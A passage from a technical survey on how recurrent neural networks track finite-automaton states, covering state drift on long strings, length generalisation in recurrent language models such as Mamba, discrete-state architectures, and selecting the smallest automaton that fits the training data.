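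Tino and colleagues mapped such failures in what they call state degradation diagrams. For each automaton state with a loop on $a$, they gave the network the shortest string leading to that state, then a run of $a$'s, then short test strings that distinguish the states. They did this for every number of $a$'s up to 100. If the outputs no longer matched the original state but matched another, they drew an arrow from the original state to the other one. A network that imitates the automaton exactly gives a diagram without arrows.

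They also applied the method to a harder seven-state machine from a collection of circuit benchmarks. A network with six state units did well on short test strings after 53 epochs. All seven states have a loop on $a$, but the network held only states 4, 6 and 7 stably.

| Automaton state | Number of $a$'s the network withstood | What it turned into |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | state 2 |
| 5 | 8 | state 1 |
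| 1 | 27 | a fixed point that stands for no state |
| 2 | 40 | a fixed point that stands for no state |

After enough $a$'s, a network in state 5 behaved as if it were in state 1, and later ended in a stable condition that has no counterpart in the machine.

Such drift need not spoil extraction. Tino and colleagues note that one can obtain the correct diagram for the four-state machine if one uses only short strings and the grid separates the regions for A, B, C and D. In the grid search, a single $a$ after $b$ is enough to draw the loop on B, so the network's behaviour after the ninth $a$ does not affect the diagram.

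These networks show that the mechanism exists and can coexist with a correct automaton, but not how often it occurs. The same paper describes a network with three state units that formed four stable fixed points for the four-state machine, one for each loop. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Manolios and Fanelli, 1994) describes networks that were trained only on short strings and often classified every test string correctly at lengths of up to 1,000. Drift is therefore a common outcome of training but not a necessary feature of a continuous state.

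A network that handles strings of every length has to keep errors from building up. Casey, whose result Tino and colleagues summarise, considered recurrent networks that work despite a small amount of noise, such as rounding errors. He proved that if the automaton for the language has a loop on some symbol, the network's update for that symbol must have an attractor, a set of states that draws in nearby ones. Every finite automaton has at least one loop or cycle for each symbol, so every such network must have attractors.

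### Long inputs in newer recurrent models

Researchers have recently returned to this question because several new language models are recurrent. Many of these models, including the Mamba family, update their state by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ may depend on the input but not on the state. In principle they can read texts of any length, yet their predictions often get much worse beyond the length used in training.

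Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose that these failures occur when long inputs produce states that the model never reached in training. In one Mamba-2 model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. After a short period of additional training fixed the failure, the distribution of these values no longer changed much past the training length. The state was larger than before at almost all positions, so large values aren't harmful in themselves.

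That additional training also tested the hypothesis. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued to train models on texts of the usual length, but started them from different states. Starting from random noise slightly helped the smallest of three Mamba-2 models but not the two larger ones. Starting from the final state of a different text worked for all three, and after 500 such training steps, models trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000. Training on the kinds of state that longer texts produce was enough, without the longer texts themselves. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in language modelling, although that setting has no known automaton to compare the states with.

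The same idea applies to the small networks. If the forgetful unit had been trained on strings of up to three 0s, its error would have been measured only at states above 0.5, so gradient descent would not have directly corrected its behaviour below that. Longer training can also make language models worse at handling long texts. One Mamba-2 model began to fail on them only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

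Other recent work asks whether a model's update can correct drift at all. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) argues that models with updates like Mamba's cannot, as long as they preserve the distinctions between states. The reason is visible in the formula. If two copies of the model read the same input from different states $h$ and $h'$, the term $B_t x_t$ cancels and

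$$h_t - h'_t = A_t\,(h_{t-1} - h'_{t-1})$$

The same matrix acts on a small unwanted deviation and on the large difference between two states that the model must keep apart, so if it shrinks one, it shrinks the other in the same proportion. Such a model can track a state only until the spread among vectors for the same state becomes too large compared with the distance between different states. A sigmoid network avoids this limit because the factor by which it scales a deviation depends on the state. The high-gain unit shrinks deviations near 0.901 and 0.053 and still keeps the two values far apart.

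*State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this explanation. It compared six models on three state-tracking tasks, training them on sequences of length 16 and testing them on sequences of up to 64. An ordinary recurrent network and a version with complex numbers stayed above 96% accuracy at every length, while Mamba, a Transformer and two other models got worse. The test sequences are fairly short, and the accuracy is averaged over all positions, including the early ones, so accuracy at the last symbol could be lower.

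Training doesn't always find a stable solution, even when the network can represent one. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) describes several studies in which models that can provably represent an exact solution fit sequences of the training length but fail on longer ones. The paper suggests that the separate input term, $B_t x_t$, may be the cause, and cites work in which models without such a term generalised to longer sequences while similar models with one failed. That term can't explain the drift in the second-order networks of the 1990s, which don't have one. Those networks could have held their states stably, and some did, so their drift must come from the weights that training reached.

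### The error at 100 and at 1,000 symbols

If drift builds up steadily, a network's error rate should keep rising with string length. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested their networks on strings of more than one length, so we can check this. The table gives the average error of the 25 networks for each training set.

| Training strings | All strings of length 1–15 | Random strings of length 100 | Random strings of length 1,000 |
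|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 4.61% | 4.59% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 7.07% | 7.68% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 26.23% | 25.89% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 48.50% | 47.47% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 61.17% | 60.24% |

Omlin and Giles explain the higher error on long strings by an internal representation that becomes "increasingly unstable" with string length. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, published the same year, they repeat this explanation and name the sigmoid and the recurrent structure as contributing causes. The rise in error from short strings to strings of length 100 is consistent with this explanation. Between 100 and 1,000 symbols, however, the error hardly changes, and in four of the five rows it falls slightly. Little can be learned from the last two rows because those networks were already close to guessing or worse, but the error in the first three could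 have risen much further.

The measured error was 4.61% after 100 symbols and 4.59% after 1,000, whereas steady accumulation would have produced a large increase. Suppose that every symbol carried the same small risk of putting the network permanently in a wrong state. The error after 1,000 symbols would then be about 38% if the network always answered wrongly in that state, or about 31% if it still answered correctly half the time.

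Most of the networks probably had a moderate error rate that stayed roughly the same, rather than a few failing completely by length 100 and many never failing. For the networks trained on 1,000 strings, the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between networks. If about 9% of the networks were guessing at random and the rest were perfect, the average would match the published one, but the standard deviation would be about 14 points.

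A rising error rate also does not always mean that a continuous state is drifting. From the same networks, Omlin and Giles also extracted larger automata that fitted the training data. With 1,000 training strings, their average error rose from 2.00% at length 100 to 4.41% at length 1,000. An automaton has no continuous state that could drift, but it can have a wrong transition that strings rarely use, and a longer string has more chances to use it.

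Omlin and Giles do not discuss why the networks' error levels off, so any explanation is an inference. One possibility is that the networks drift early and then stay in a wrong but stable state. In the seven-state machine of Tino and colleagues, the slowest state to drift did so after 40 repetitions of the same symbol, and no further drift would have happened between 100 and 1,000. In a random string, however, the runs that can cause drift keep recurring. A random string of 1,000 symbols contains about eight runs of six or more 0s on average, and one of 100 symbols contains fewer than one. For early drift to explain the plateau, the risk of drift would have to be confined to the first part of the string, for example because the string soon reaches a state that the network holds stably and the automaton never leaves.

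The other possibility is that some input sequences reset the network's state. In the hand-picked network for the 000 language, reading a 1 from any stored accepting vector brings each unit to within about 0.03 of its value in (1, 0). A single 1 therefore nearly removes any deviation that built up during the preceding 0s. If a network in a wrong state regularly reads such a sequence, it returns to the right state, and its answer depends mainly on the last part of the string.

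Let $h$ be the chance per symbol that a network on the right track slips into a wrong state, and $r$ the chance that a network in a wrong state returns. The share of strings on which it is in a wrong state then settles at

$$\frac{h}{h+r}$$

whatever the length of the string. One slip in about 480 symbols and a return after about 23 on average would give 4.6%, and the share would be almost at this level by length 100. The same values predict an error of about 2% on strings of around 15 symbols, more than the 0.84% that Omlin and Giles measured. Slips would therefore have to be rarer near the start, which is plausible if the state needs several symbols to drift across a boundary.

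Some languages don't allow such corrections. In grammar 5, each symbol swaps the four states in pairs, so two different states never merge. A network that follows the right transitions from a wrong state therefore stays in a wrong state, and its final answer is right only if that state happens to have the same label as the correct one. In grammar 4, a network that wrongly enters the rejecting state D can't leave it if it follows the rules from then on.

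One could distinguish the two explanations by running a network and the correct automaton on the same strings of 1,000 symbols and comparing their states after each symbol. Under the reset explanation, the network's state would repeatedly stop matching the automaton's and then match it again. Under the early-drift explanation, it would stop matching at most once, near the beginning, and would not match again.

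## Networks made to keep discrete states

If drift causes the gap, a network whose state cannot drift should do as well on long strings as the automata extracted from ordinary networks. Several researchers have built such networks by forcing the state back towards a limited number of points after every symbol.

To judge a network made to keep discrete states, it is better to compare its error on long strings with that of an ordinary network trained on the same data. The gap in accuracy between the network and its extracted automaton is a poor measure. When a network can only be in finitely many states, an automaton read directly from it agrees with it on every string, so the gap is zero even if both are badly wrong.

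### Rounding the state after each symbol

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, forced second-order networks to use isolated points as states. *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, a conference paper on the same work, first describes how networks behave without this change. They trained ordinary networks with four or five state units on Tomita's grammars 1, 4, 5 and 7, and on a vending machine that accepts coin sequences worth more than 30 cents. Each training set had 100 to 300 strings, with a maximum length of 10 to 20 symbols.

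During training, the state vectors formed well-separated groups, but on longer strings the groups spread out and merged. For grammar 4, this already happened on test strings of up to 50 symbols in a network trained on strings of up to 15. The same happened in 14 of the 15 networks that had learned their task, not counting the vending machine, which accepts every long string.

Rounding each unit to 0 or 1 before the next step keeps a network's states discrete. When Zeng and colleagues added rounding to a network they had already trained, its accuracy on its training set fell from 100% to 85%, and it did even worse on longer strings. Ordinary training puts the groups of states wherever they reduce the error, which may not be near the corners of the state space, where every unit is 0 or 1.

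The hand-picked network for the 000 language has this problem. It records a single 0 by raising its second unit from 0.00 to about 0.4, which rounds back to 0. The rounded network is therefore at (1, 0) after a 0, just as it is after a 1. Another 0 gives (1.00, 0.38), which rounds to (1, 0) again. Rounding stops the drift, but it also erases the record of each 0, so the network accepts every string, like the automaton that the grid with $q = 2$ produced.

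Zeng and colleagues therefore rounded during training as well, so that the weights could adapt to it. In their network, a unit's next value is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if its weighted input is at least } 0 \\ 0.2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent can't work with this function directly. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the error. Zeng and colleagues instead used the slope of the sigmoid at the same input, which they call a pseudo-gradient. This slope is large when the unit is close to switching.

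A network with four such units has 16 possible state vectors. The one trained on grammar 4 used six of them, and minimising the resulting six-state machine gave the correct four-state automaton. Zeng and colleagues report similar results for the other grammars. Once such a network implements the correct automaton, it classifies strings of any length correctly.

This is the most direct test of the drift explanation, because the architecture and the training data stayed the same. However, the conference paper describes the decline of the ordinary networks in words and scatter plots, without error rates on long strings. It shows that rounding removes the instability, but not how much rounding improves accuracy.

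### Pulling the state towards learned centres

In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (1994), Das and Mozer objected that rounding makes the error surface flat in most places and discontinuous elsewhere. They made the rounding gradual and let the network learn where its discrete states should be.

They assume that each state vector $h$ is really one of a few true states $c_1, \dots, c_T$, blurred by Gaussian noise because the weights are inexact. If state $i$ has prior probability $q_i$ and its noise has spread $\sigma_i$, the probability that $h$ came from it is

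$$p(i \mid h) = \frac{q_i\,\sigma_i^{-N} e^{-|h-c_i|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_j q_j\,\sigma_j^{-N} e^{-|h-c_j|^2/2\sigma_j^2}}$$

where $N$ is the number of state units. The network replaces $h$ with the average of the centres, weighted by these probabilities, and goes on from there. The spreads shrink as the training error falls. At zero error, the average becomes the single most probable centre and the state is exactly discrete.

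Gradient descent adjusts the centres, spreads and priors along with the weights. Training starts with more centres than the task should need, and a penalty on the entropy of the priors removes the extra ones.

Without the pull, the forgetful unit from the previous section drifted from 0.92 to below the threshold of 0.5 after four 0s. Suppose we add the pull, with centres at 0.9 and 0.1, equal priors and a spread of 0.2. The first 0 still takes the state to 0.743, but the pull moves it back to 0.894. The second 0 takes it to 0.727, and the pull returns it to 0.892. The state settles near 0.891, so the unit accepts strings of every length, although its weights haven't changed.

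Das and Mozer tested their method on all seven Tomita grammars, with 50 to 150 training strings and a maximum length of 5 to 10 symbols, depending on the grammar. They compared two versions of the method with an ordinary network, a network with rounding like that of Zeng and colleagues, and a network whose states they clustered only after training. For each method and grammar, they averaged the errors of ten networks on 3,000 new strings. Half of these strings were accepted and half rejected, which avoids the problem of rare accepted strings.

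Both versions of the method did better than the three alternatives, and the version described here did best. It beat clustering after training, the alternative closest to extraction, so discrete states worked better when the network had learned to use them. But Das and Mozer show the errors only in bar charts and do not state how long the test strings were, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from preventing drift.

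Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied a similar idea to newer types of recurrent network. An ordinary step first produces a vector $u$. The network compares $u$ with $k$ learned centres $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and moves to a weighted average of them:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot s_j/\tau}}, \qquad h = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. Wang and Niepert prove that as $\tau$ approaches 0, a network of this kind with no other memory behaves exactly like a deterministic finite automaton. In most experiments they used $\tau = 1$, which gave almost the same behaviour on grammar 1. In a longer paper, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022), Wang, Lawrence and Niepert name the network of Zeng and colleagues as the most similar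 earlier work. The main difference is that the weighted average has a true gradient, so training doesn't need a substitute gradient.

Wang and Niepert used gated recurrent units, a common type of recurrent network without a separate memory, for the Tomita grammars. Each network had 50 centres available, but after training, those for grammars 1 to 4 and 7 used only one centre for each state in the smallest correct automaton. Extraction gave that automaton each time.

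Their error rates for strings of up to 1,000 symbols come from a different task, balanced parentheses. This language isn't regular, because the number of open parentheses has no limit. They therefore used LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a second vector, called the cell state, whose values can grow without a fixed bound. The centres constrain only the first vector. A third version also had peepholes, connections that let the cell state influence what the network stores and forgets. The networks trained on parentheses nested at most five deep. The table shows their error rates after training on the larger of two training sets.

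| Nesting depth | Maximum length | LSTM | With centres | With centres and peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 200 | 20.7% | 22.7% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

With the smaller training set, the centres alone reduce the error at depth 10 from 40.9% to 27.9%, but at depth 20 it stays at about 51%. The large improvement appears only with peepholes. The comparison includes no LSTM with peepholes but without centres, so we can't tell whether the peepholes or the centres were responsible. Success on this task also depends on counting in the cell state, so the table provides little evidence about whether discrete states close the gap on regular languages.

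### Programming an automaton into a sigmoid network

In their 1996 paper on constructing automata, Omlin and Giles worked in the opposite direction, starting from an automaton and setting the weights of a second-order sigmoid network so that it gives the same answers as the automaton on strings of every length. The network has one unit for each automaton state and one output unit. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the units for all other states close to 0.

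A single number $H$, the weight strength, determines all the weights:

- If reading a symbol in state $j$ leads to state $i$, the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ for that symbol is $+H$.
- If the symbol leads out of state $j$, the weight from unit $j$ to itself is $-H$.
- The weight from unit $j$ to the output unit is $+H$ if the symbol leads to an accepting state and $-H$ if it leads to a rejecting one.
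- Every unit also receives a constant input of $-H/2$, and all other weights are 0.

In the automaton for the 000 language with $H = 10$, unit A starts at 1 and units B, C and D start at 0. When the automaton reads a 0, unit B receives $-5 + 10 = 5$ and rises to 0.993. Unit A receives $-5 - 10 = -15$ and falls almost to 0, while C and D receive only the constant $-5$ and end up at 0.007. A second 0 switches B off and raises C to 0.992.

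The small values of the inactive units are the danger. Each one leaks through the $+H$ weights into other units, and over many steps the leakage could build up until the states are no longer distinct. Let $D$ be the largest number of states from which one and the same symbol leads to the same next state. In the worst case, a unit that should be off receives leakage from $D$ units with value $x$, so that its own next value is

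$$g\big(H(Dx - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

For the off units to stay low on strings of any length, this update must have a low stable fixed point, $\phi^-$. If it does, their values start at 0 and never rise above $\phi^-$. A unit that should switch on receives the value $y$ of the previously active unit, and in the worst case its own leftover value counts against it. Its next value is then at least

$$g\big(H(y - \phi^- - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

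This update needs a high stable fixed point. Without the leakage term, the update is the one-unit network of the previous section with gain $H$ and no offset, which needs a gain above 4. Leakage raises the required gain. Solving both conditions numerically gives the weight strength above which the states are certain to stay apart.

| Largest number of states that one symbol sends to the same state ($D$) | $H$ must exceed about |
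|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 |

In the 000 automaton, reading a 1 in state A, B or C leads to A, so $D = 3$ and a strength of 10 is enough. The output unit needs a further condition because it receives leakage from every state unit. Even for $D = 100$, the required strength is moderate, and it doesn't depend on string length.

Real automata often need a smaller $H$ than this worst case. Omlin and Giles built a network for a random automaton with 100 states and tested it on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000. The error fell steeply between $H = 5$ and $H = 6$, and above 6.3 the network made no mistakes. One reason is that a unit receives no leakage when no state leads to its state on the current symbol. The unit then drops to $g(-H/2)$ or lower, which wipes out whatever had built up. The construction also tolerates small random values in place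 of the zero weights, and larger ones as $H$ increases.

A sigmoid network with finite weights can therefore hold the states of any finite automaton indefinitely. Omlin and Giles stress that they have proved only that such networks exist, and do not claim that training can find them.

### Stable states from ordinary training

Some networks become stable without any special mechanism. How this happens can be described using the saturated network, which is the limit of a network as all its weights and constant inputs are multiplied by the same factor and that factor grows without limit. The sigmoid becomes a step, and each unit takes only the values 0 or 1 (or −1 and 1 if the network uses tanh instead). With $N$ units there are at most $2^N$ states, so the saturated network is a finite automaton.

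A trained network can be far from its saturated version. Zeng and colleagues in effect ran the saturated version of a trained network when they rounded its units to 0 and 1, and it was wrong on 15% of the training strings. Omlin and Giles's programmed networks are close to their saturated versions by design, because increasing $H$ only pushes the units nearer to 0 and 1.

Manolios and Fanelli's networks had first-order connections and two recurrent layers, and often made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that with enough training such networks can become true finite automata, because their dynamics develop attractors. It also describes a measure of how tightly the state vectors cluster, and this measure correlates with stability on long strings.

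By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that 14 of 15 networks were unstable, also after training on short strings. The architectures differ, but the amount of training may matter too. Zeng and colleagues counted an ordinary network as trained once its error on each string was below 0.2, which took fewer than 500 passes. More training might have pushed the states further apart, though they did not test this.

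In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) studied how networks change after they have learned their task. They trained tanh networks with 100 units on the Tomita grammars, using 100,000 strings of length 100. The networks had to predict after every symbol whether the string so far belonged to the language, which gives about ten million labels. Within a few epochs, all of them reached 100% accuracy on strings longer than those in training, but their states still changed with further training.

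To measure this, Merrill and Tsilivis started with one state per prefix and merged states, as Alquézar and Sanfeliu had done. They merged two states if the network gave both prefixes the same label and the angle between its two state vectors was small enough. The fewer states remained, the more the network had gathered equivalent prefixes at the same point. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp temporary rises. For grammar 6, a network had 100% accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs, but extracting a correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20.

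They offer an explanation that they call speculative. The weights of their networks kept growing during training, which should bring a network closer to its saturated version and thus to a finite automaton. The high-gain unit in the previous section fits this explanation, since a higher gain gave it two stable values. But growing weights do not guarantee stability. In the two-unit network of Tino and colleagues, a growing inhibitory weight removed a stable state that the network needed.

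The results from stable networks partly support the drift explanation. When a network keeps its states distinct and has learned the right transitions, its errors on long strings disappear, and the automaton no longer has an advantage. But these results don't show that drift caused most of the gap in the early experiments. Merrill and Tsilivis gave their networks far more information than the 50 to 1,000 labelled strings that Omlin and Giles used, and more data can correct wrong transitions as well as stabilise the states.

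### The cost in training, and stable states that are wrong

In their paper on rule extraction, Omlin and Giles object that Zeng and colleagues and Das and Mozer report better generalisation but do not address whether their methods make networks harder to train. An automaton that an ordinary network learns easily might be difficult for one with a restricted state space.

The available evidence doesn't answer this. Zeng and colleagues report that their rounded networks needed about 30% more epochs on average, a modest increase for automata of two to seven states. The comparison is rough because they used different criteria to stop training the two kinds of network. Das and Mozer replaced every run that failed to learn its training set, for all the methods, so their results describe only the networks that learned. They do not say how many runs they replaced.

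Wang and Niepert found a negligible difference in training time, but they tried their method only on grammars that an ordinary network had learned perfectly within an hour, which excluded grammars 5 and 6. A fair test of trainability would have to include such grammars and count the failures of both kinds of network.

Extracting an automaton avoids this drawback, because the network can use its whole continuous state space during training and the researcher makes the states discrete afterwards. As the fall to 85% shows, this works only if the division into states fits the groups that the network has formed. With grid extraction, the researcher can try several values of $q$ until one does, whereas simple rounding has only one threshold per unit.

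Even a perfectly stable network can have learned the wrong automaton. Training pushes the network to classify the training strings correctly, and many different automata do that. The larger automata that Omlin and Giles extracted from networks trained on 1,000 strings fitted the training data, and their states could not drift. On strings of length 1,000 they were still wrong almost as often as the networks, while the smallest consistent automata made hardly any mistakes. In this experiment, nearly all of the improvement at that length came from choosing the right automaton rather than from having discrete states.

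## Choosing the smallest automaton that fits

Keeping only the smallest extracted automaton that fits the training strings amounts to a second round of learning. It uses the training labels again and adds a preference for small automata, which was not part of the network's training.

### Two automata that fit the same strings

This choice can greatly affect the result, as it does for the one-unit network that should accept every string of 0s but whose state drifts below the threshold at the fourth 0. At $q = 2$, extraction gave the correct one-state automaton. At $q = 10$, each interval is only 0.1 wide, and the search follows the drifting state through five cells.

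| Cell | Stored value | Next cell on 0 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 (start) | 0.920 | 0.7–0.8 | accept |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.743 | 0.6–0.7 | accept |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.629 | 0.5–0.6 | accept |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.547 | 0.4–0.5 | accept |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.485 | 0.4–0.5 | reject |

The network moves from 0.485 to 0.439, which is in the same cell, so the search adds a loop and stops. Minimisation can't merge any of the five states, because each is a different number of 0s away from rejection. The resulting automaton accepts strings of up to three symbols and rejects all longer ones, as the network does, so its fidelity is 100% and it makes all of the network's errors.

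Suppose the training set consists of the four strings with at most three 0s, all labelled accept. Both automata and the network fit it perfectly. Choosing the automaton with fewer states gives the right answer here, but nothing in the labels favours it. If the target language had been "at most three 0s", the four strings would have had the same labels, but the network and the five-state automaton would have been right on every string, and choosing the automaton with fewer states would have been a mistake.

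The five-state automaton's errors are in transitions that no training string uses. Strings of up to three symbols use only its first three transitions, so the step into the rejecting state and the loop there depend entirely on how the network behaves outside its training data. The one-state automaton has a single transition, which every training string except the empty one uses.

In this example, every level from $q = 2$ to $q = 9$ gives the one-state automaton after minimisation, and so does $q = 11$. An experimenter who starts at $q = 2$ and stops at the first automaton that fits would never see the five-state one.

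### Separating discrete states from selection

Omlin and Giles extracted automata at every level from $q = 2$ to $q = 10$, so each of their networks yielded up to nine candidates. Some of those from $q = 2$ or 3 did not fit the training data. One network yielded three different automata, one each at $q = 3$, 6 and 8, that all labelled the 1,000 training strings correctly. The one from $q = 3$ was the target automaton, while the other two made mistakes on new strings.

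In all their experiments, the consistent automaton from the lowest level also had the fewest states, so the usual search upwards from $q = 2$ finds it first. They decided against choosing an automaton by its accuracy on held-out strings, which would have left fewer strings for training.

The other consistent automata were not chosen for their size, so the difference between their error and the network's roughly measures how much discrete states help. The difference between their error and the smallest automaton's shows how much choosing the smallest one helps further.

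| Training strings | Test strings | Network error | Other consistent automata | Smallest consistent automaton | Share of the gap that the other automata close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | length 1–15 | 0.84% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 80% |
| 1,000 | length 100 | 4.61% | 2.00% | 0.02% | 57% |
| 1,000 | length 1,000 | 4.59% | 4.41% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 700 | length 1–15 | 1.63% | 0.52% | 0.10% | 73% |
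| 700 | length 100 | 7.07% | 3.24% | 1.35% | 67% |
| 700 | length 1,000 | 7.68% | 6.79% | 0.92% | 13% |
| 300 | length 1–15 | 9.74% | 4.93% | 3.21% | 74% |
| 300 | length 100 | 26.23% | 19.84% | 12.00% | 45% |
| 300 | length 1,000 | 25.89% | 24.93% | 12.39% | 7% |

On strings of up to 15 symbols, discrete states account for about three quarters of the improvement. At length 1,000, choosing the smallest automaton that fits accounts for 87% to 96% of it. The larger automata lose their advantage as strings get longer, probably because some of their rarely used transitions are wrong.

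This division is approximate, because the other automata also had to pass one selection test, fitting the training data. It is also unclear whether the smallest automaton was counted among the others when it reappeared at a higher level. If it was, their average in the table includes copies of it, so the automata that differed from it did worse than that average, and the effect of selection would be larger.

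Choosing by size stops helping when there is very little training data. After training on 50 strings, the smallest automata did worse than the others at all three test lengths, though by at most one percentage point and with overlapping confidence intervals. With 100 training strings, the networks were wrong on an average of 38.09% of the strings of up to 15 symbols and the smallest automata on 38.19%, which contradicts Omlin and Giles's conclusion that the smallest consistent automaton always outperformed the network.

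### Why fewer states make a good fit more convincing

Omlin and Giles suspect that large automata overfit, meaning that they match the training strings without capturing the rule behind them. A standard argument from learning theory makes this more precise. Let $H$ be a set of automata fixed in advance, and draw $m$ training strings independently from some distribution. An automaton that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of this distribution labels all $m$ strings correctly with probability

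$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

The chance that at least one automaton in $H$ with an error of $\varepsilon$ or more fits the data is therefore at most $|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every automaton in $H$ that fits the data has

$$\text{error} \le \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

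The bound depends on how many automata there are to choose from. An automaton with $n$ states over two symbols has $n$ labels and $2n$ transitions, each with $n$ possible destinations. If the first state is always the start state, there are at most $n^{2n} \cdot 2^n$ such automata. The table gives the bound for $\delta = 0.05$.

| States | 1,000 training strings | 300 training strings | 50 training strings |
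|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7% | 5.6% | 34% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 19% | no limit |
| 30 | 23% | 76% | no limit |
| 100 | 99% | no limit | no limit |

Fitting 1,000 random strings is therefore strong evidence for a ten-state automaton but practically none for a 100-state one, because there are so many 100-state automata that a bad one could easily fit by chance. The count includes each automaton once for every way of numbering its states. Giles and colleagues quote an estimate that corrects for this, which lowers the bound for ten states and 1,000 strings from 5.6% to about 4.3%.

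The bound doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because it requires training strings drawn at random, and Omlin and Giles took the first accepted and rejected strings in order, starting with the shortest. Even with random training strings, the bound would only limit the error on new strings from the same distribution, and the test strings were up to 1,000 symbols long. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so a large automaton that fits the data can still be right.

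In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study training on short strings and testing on long ones. Their learner sees the labels of all strings up to some length and returns the automaton with the fewest states among those that fit them. They prove that if the target has $n$ states, strings of up to $2n-2$ symbols are enough for this learner to be right on strings of every length. They also show that no other learning algorithm can guarantee success from shorter strings than this one needs.

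The number $2n-2$ follows from the way minimisation splits groups of states. The target fits the data, so the learner's automaton has at most $n$ states, and the two machines together have at most $2n$. Minimisation sorts these states into an accepting and a rejecting group, then splits the groups according to where one further symbol leads, then two, and so on. Each round before the process stops adds at least one group, and there can be at most $2n$ groups, so there are at most $2n-2$ such rounds. The two start states must end in the same group, because otherwise some string of at most $2n-2$ symbols would separate them and the learner's automaton would not fit the data. The two machines therefore accept the same language.

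For the four-state 000 language, the guarantee requires all 127 strings of up to six symbols. For Omlin and Giles's ten-state target, it requires all 524,287 strings of up to 18. Omlin and Giles came close to perfect results with 1,000, so their random target must have been much easier to identify than the worst case. The guarantee also concerns the smallest of all automata that fit, while extraction gives only the smallest of up to nine candidates, so choosing by size can't recover the right automaton if it isn't among them.

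Counting also explains why 50 strings were too few. There are roughly $2^{58}$ different ten-state automata, and 50 accept-or-reject labels carry only about 50 bits of information, so many ten-state automata must fit the labels equally well. Some smaller automata may fit too, and the preference for few states would then wrongly select one of them.

### Learning an automaton from the strings alone

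If extracted rules generalise better mainly because extraction favours automata with few states, one could apply that preference directly to the training strings, without a network. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Researchers have developed fast approximate methods and slower exact ones.

Alquézar and Sanfeliu used a network's state vectors to guide state merging, which is also the main approximate method without a network. *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* (Soubki and Heinz, 2023) describes the version that uses only the strings. This version starts from a prefix tree, with one state for each prefix and a label wherever a training string ends, and tries to merge pairs of states.

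Suppose the training data label 00 and 1 as accepted and 10 as rejected. If the algorithm merges the state after 0 with the state after 00, the transition between them becomes a loop, and the automaton generalises beyond its data by accepting every non-empty run of 0s. If the algorithm instead merges the state after 0 with the state after 1, a further 0 leads to both the accepting state for 00 and the rejecting state for 10. These two states can't merge, so the algorithm undoes the first merger.

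The algorithms differ in which states they try to merge first. RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) starts with the states closest to the start state. It runs in polynomial time and finds the correct automaton whenever the data contain a characteristic sample, which is a certain set of informative strings. EDSM (Evidence Driven State Merging) first tries the merger with the highest score, which depends on how many training strings would end in the merged state. It has no comparable guarantee but outperformed other state-merging algorithms in a competition in the late 1990s.

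When Merrill and Tsilivis let a trained network guide the mergers, the minimised automata reliably had the fewest possible states for six of the seven Tomita grammars. For grammar 7, three of five runs found the correct smallest automaton. The network provides information about which prefixes are equivalent, but the labels can also provide this if there are enough labelled strings.

According to *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025), current exact methods typically build a prefix tree and encode the search for the smallest automaton as a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula for $n$ states requires that each prefix gets one of $n$ states, that no state contains both an accepted and a rejected string, and that prefixes in the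 same state still share a state after the same next symbol. The search starts with a small $n$ and raises it until a solver finds a solution, which is an automaton of the smallest possible size.

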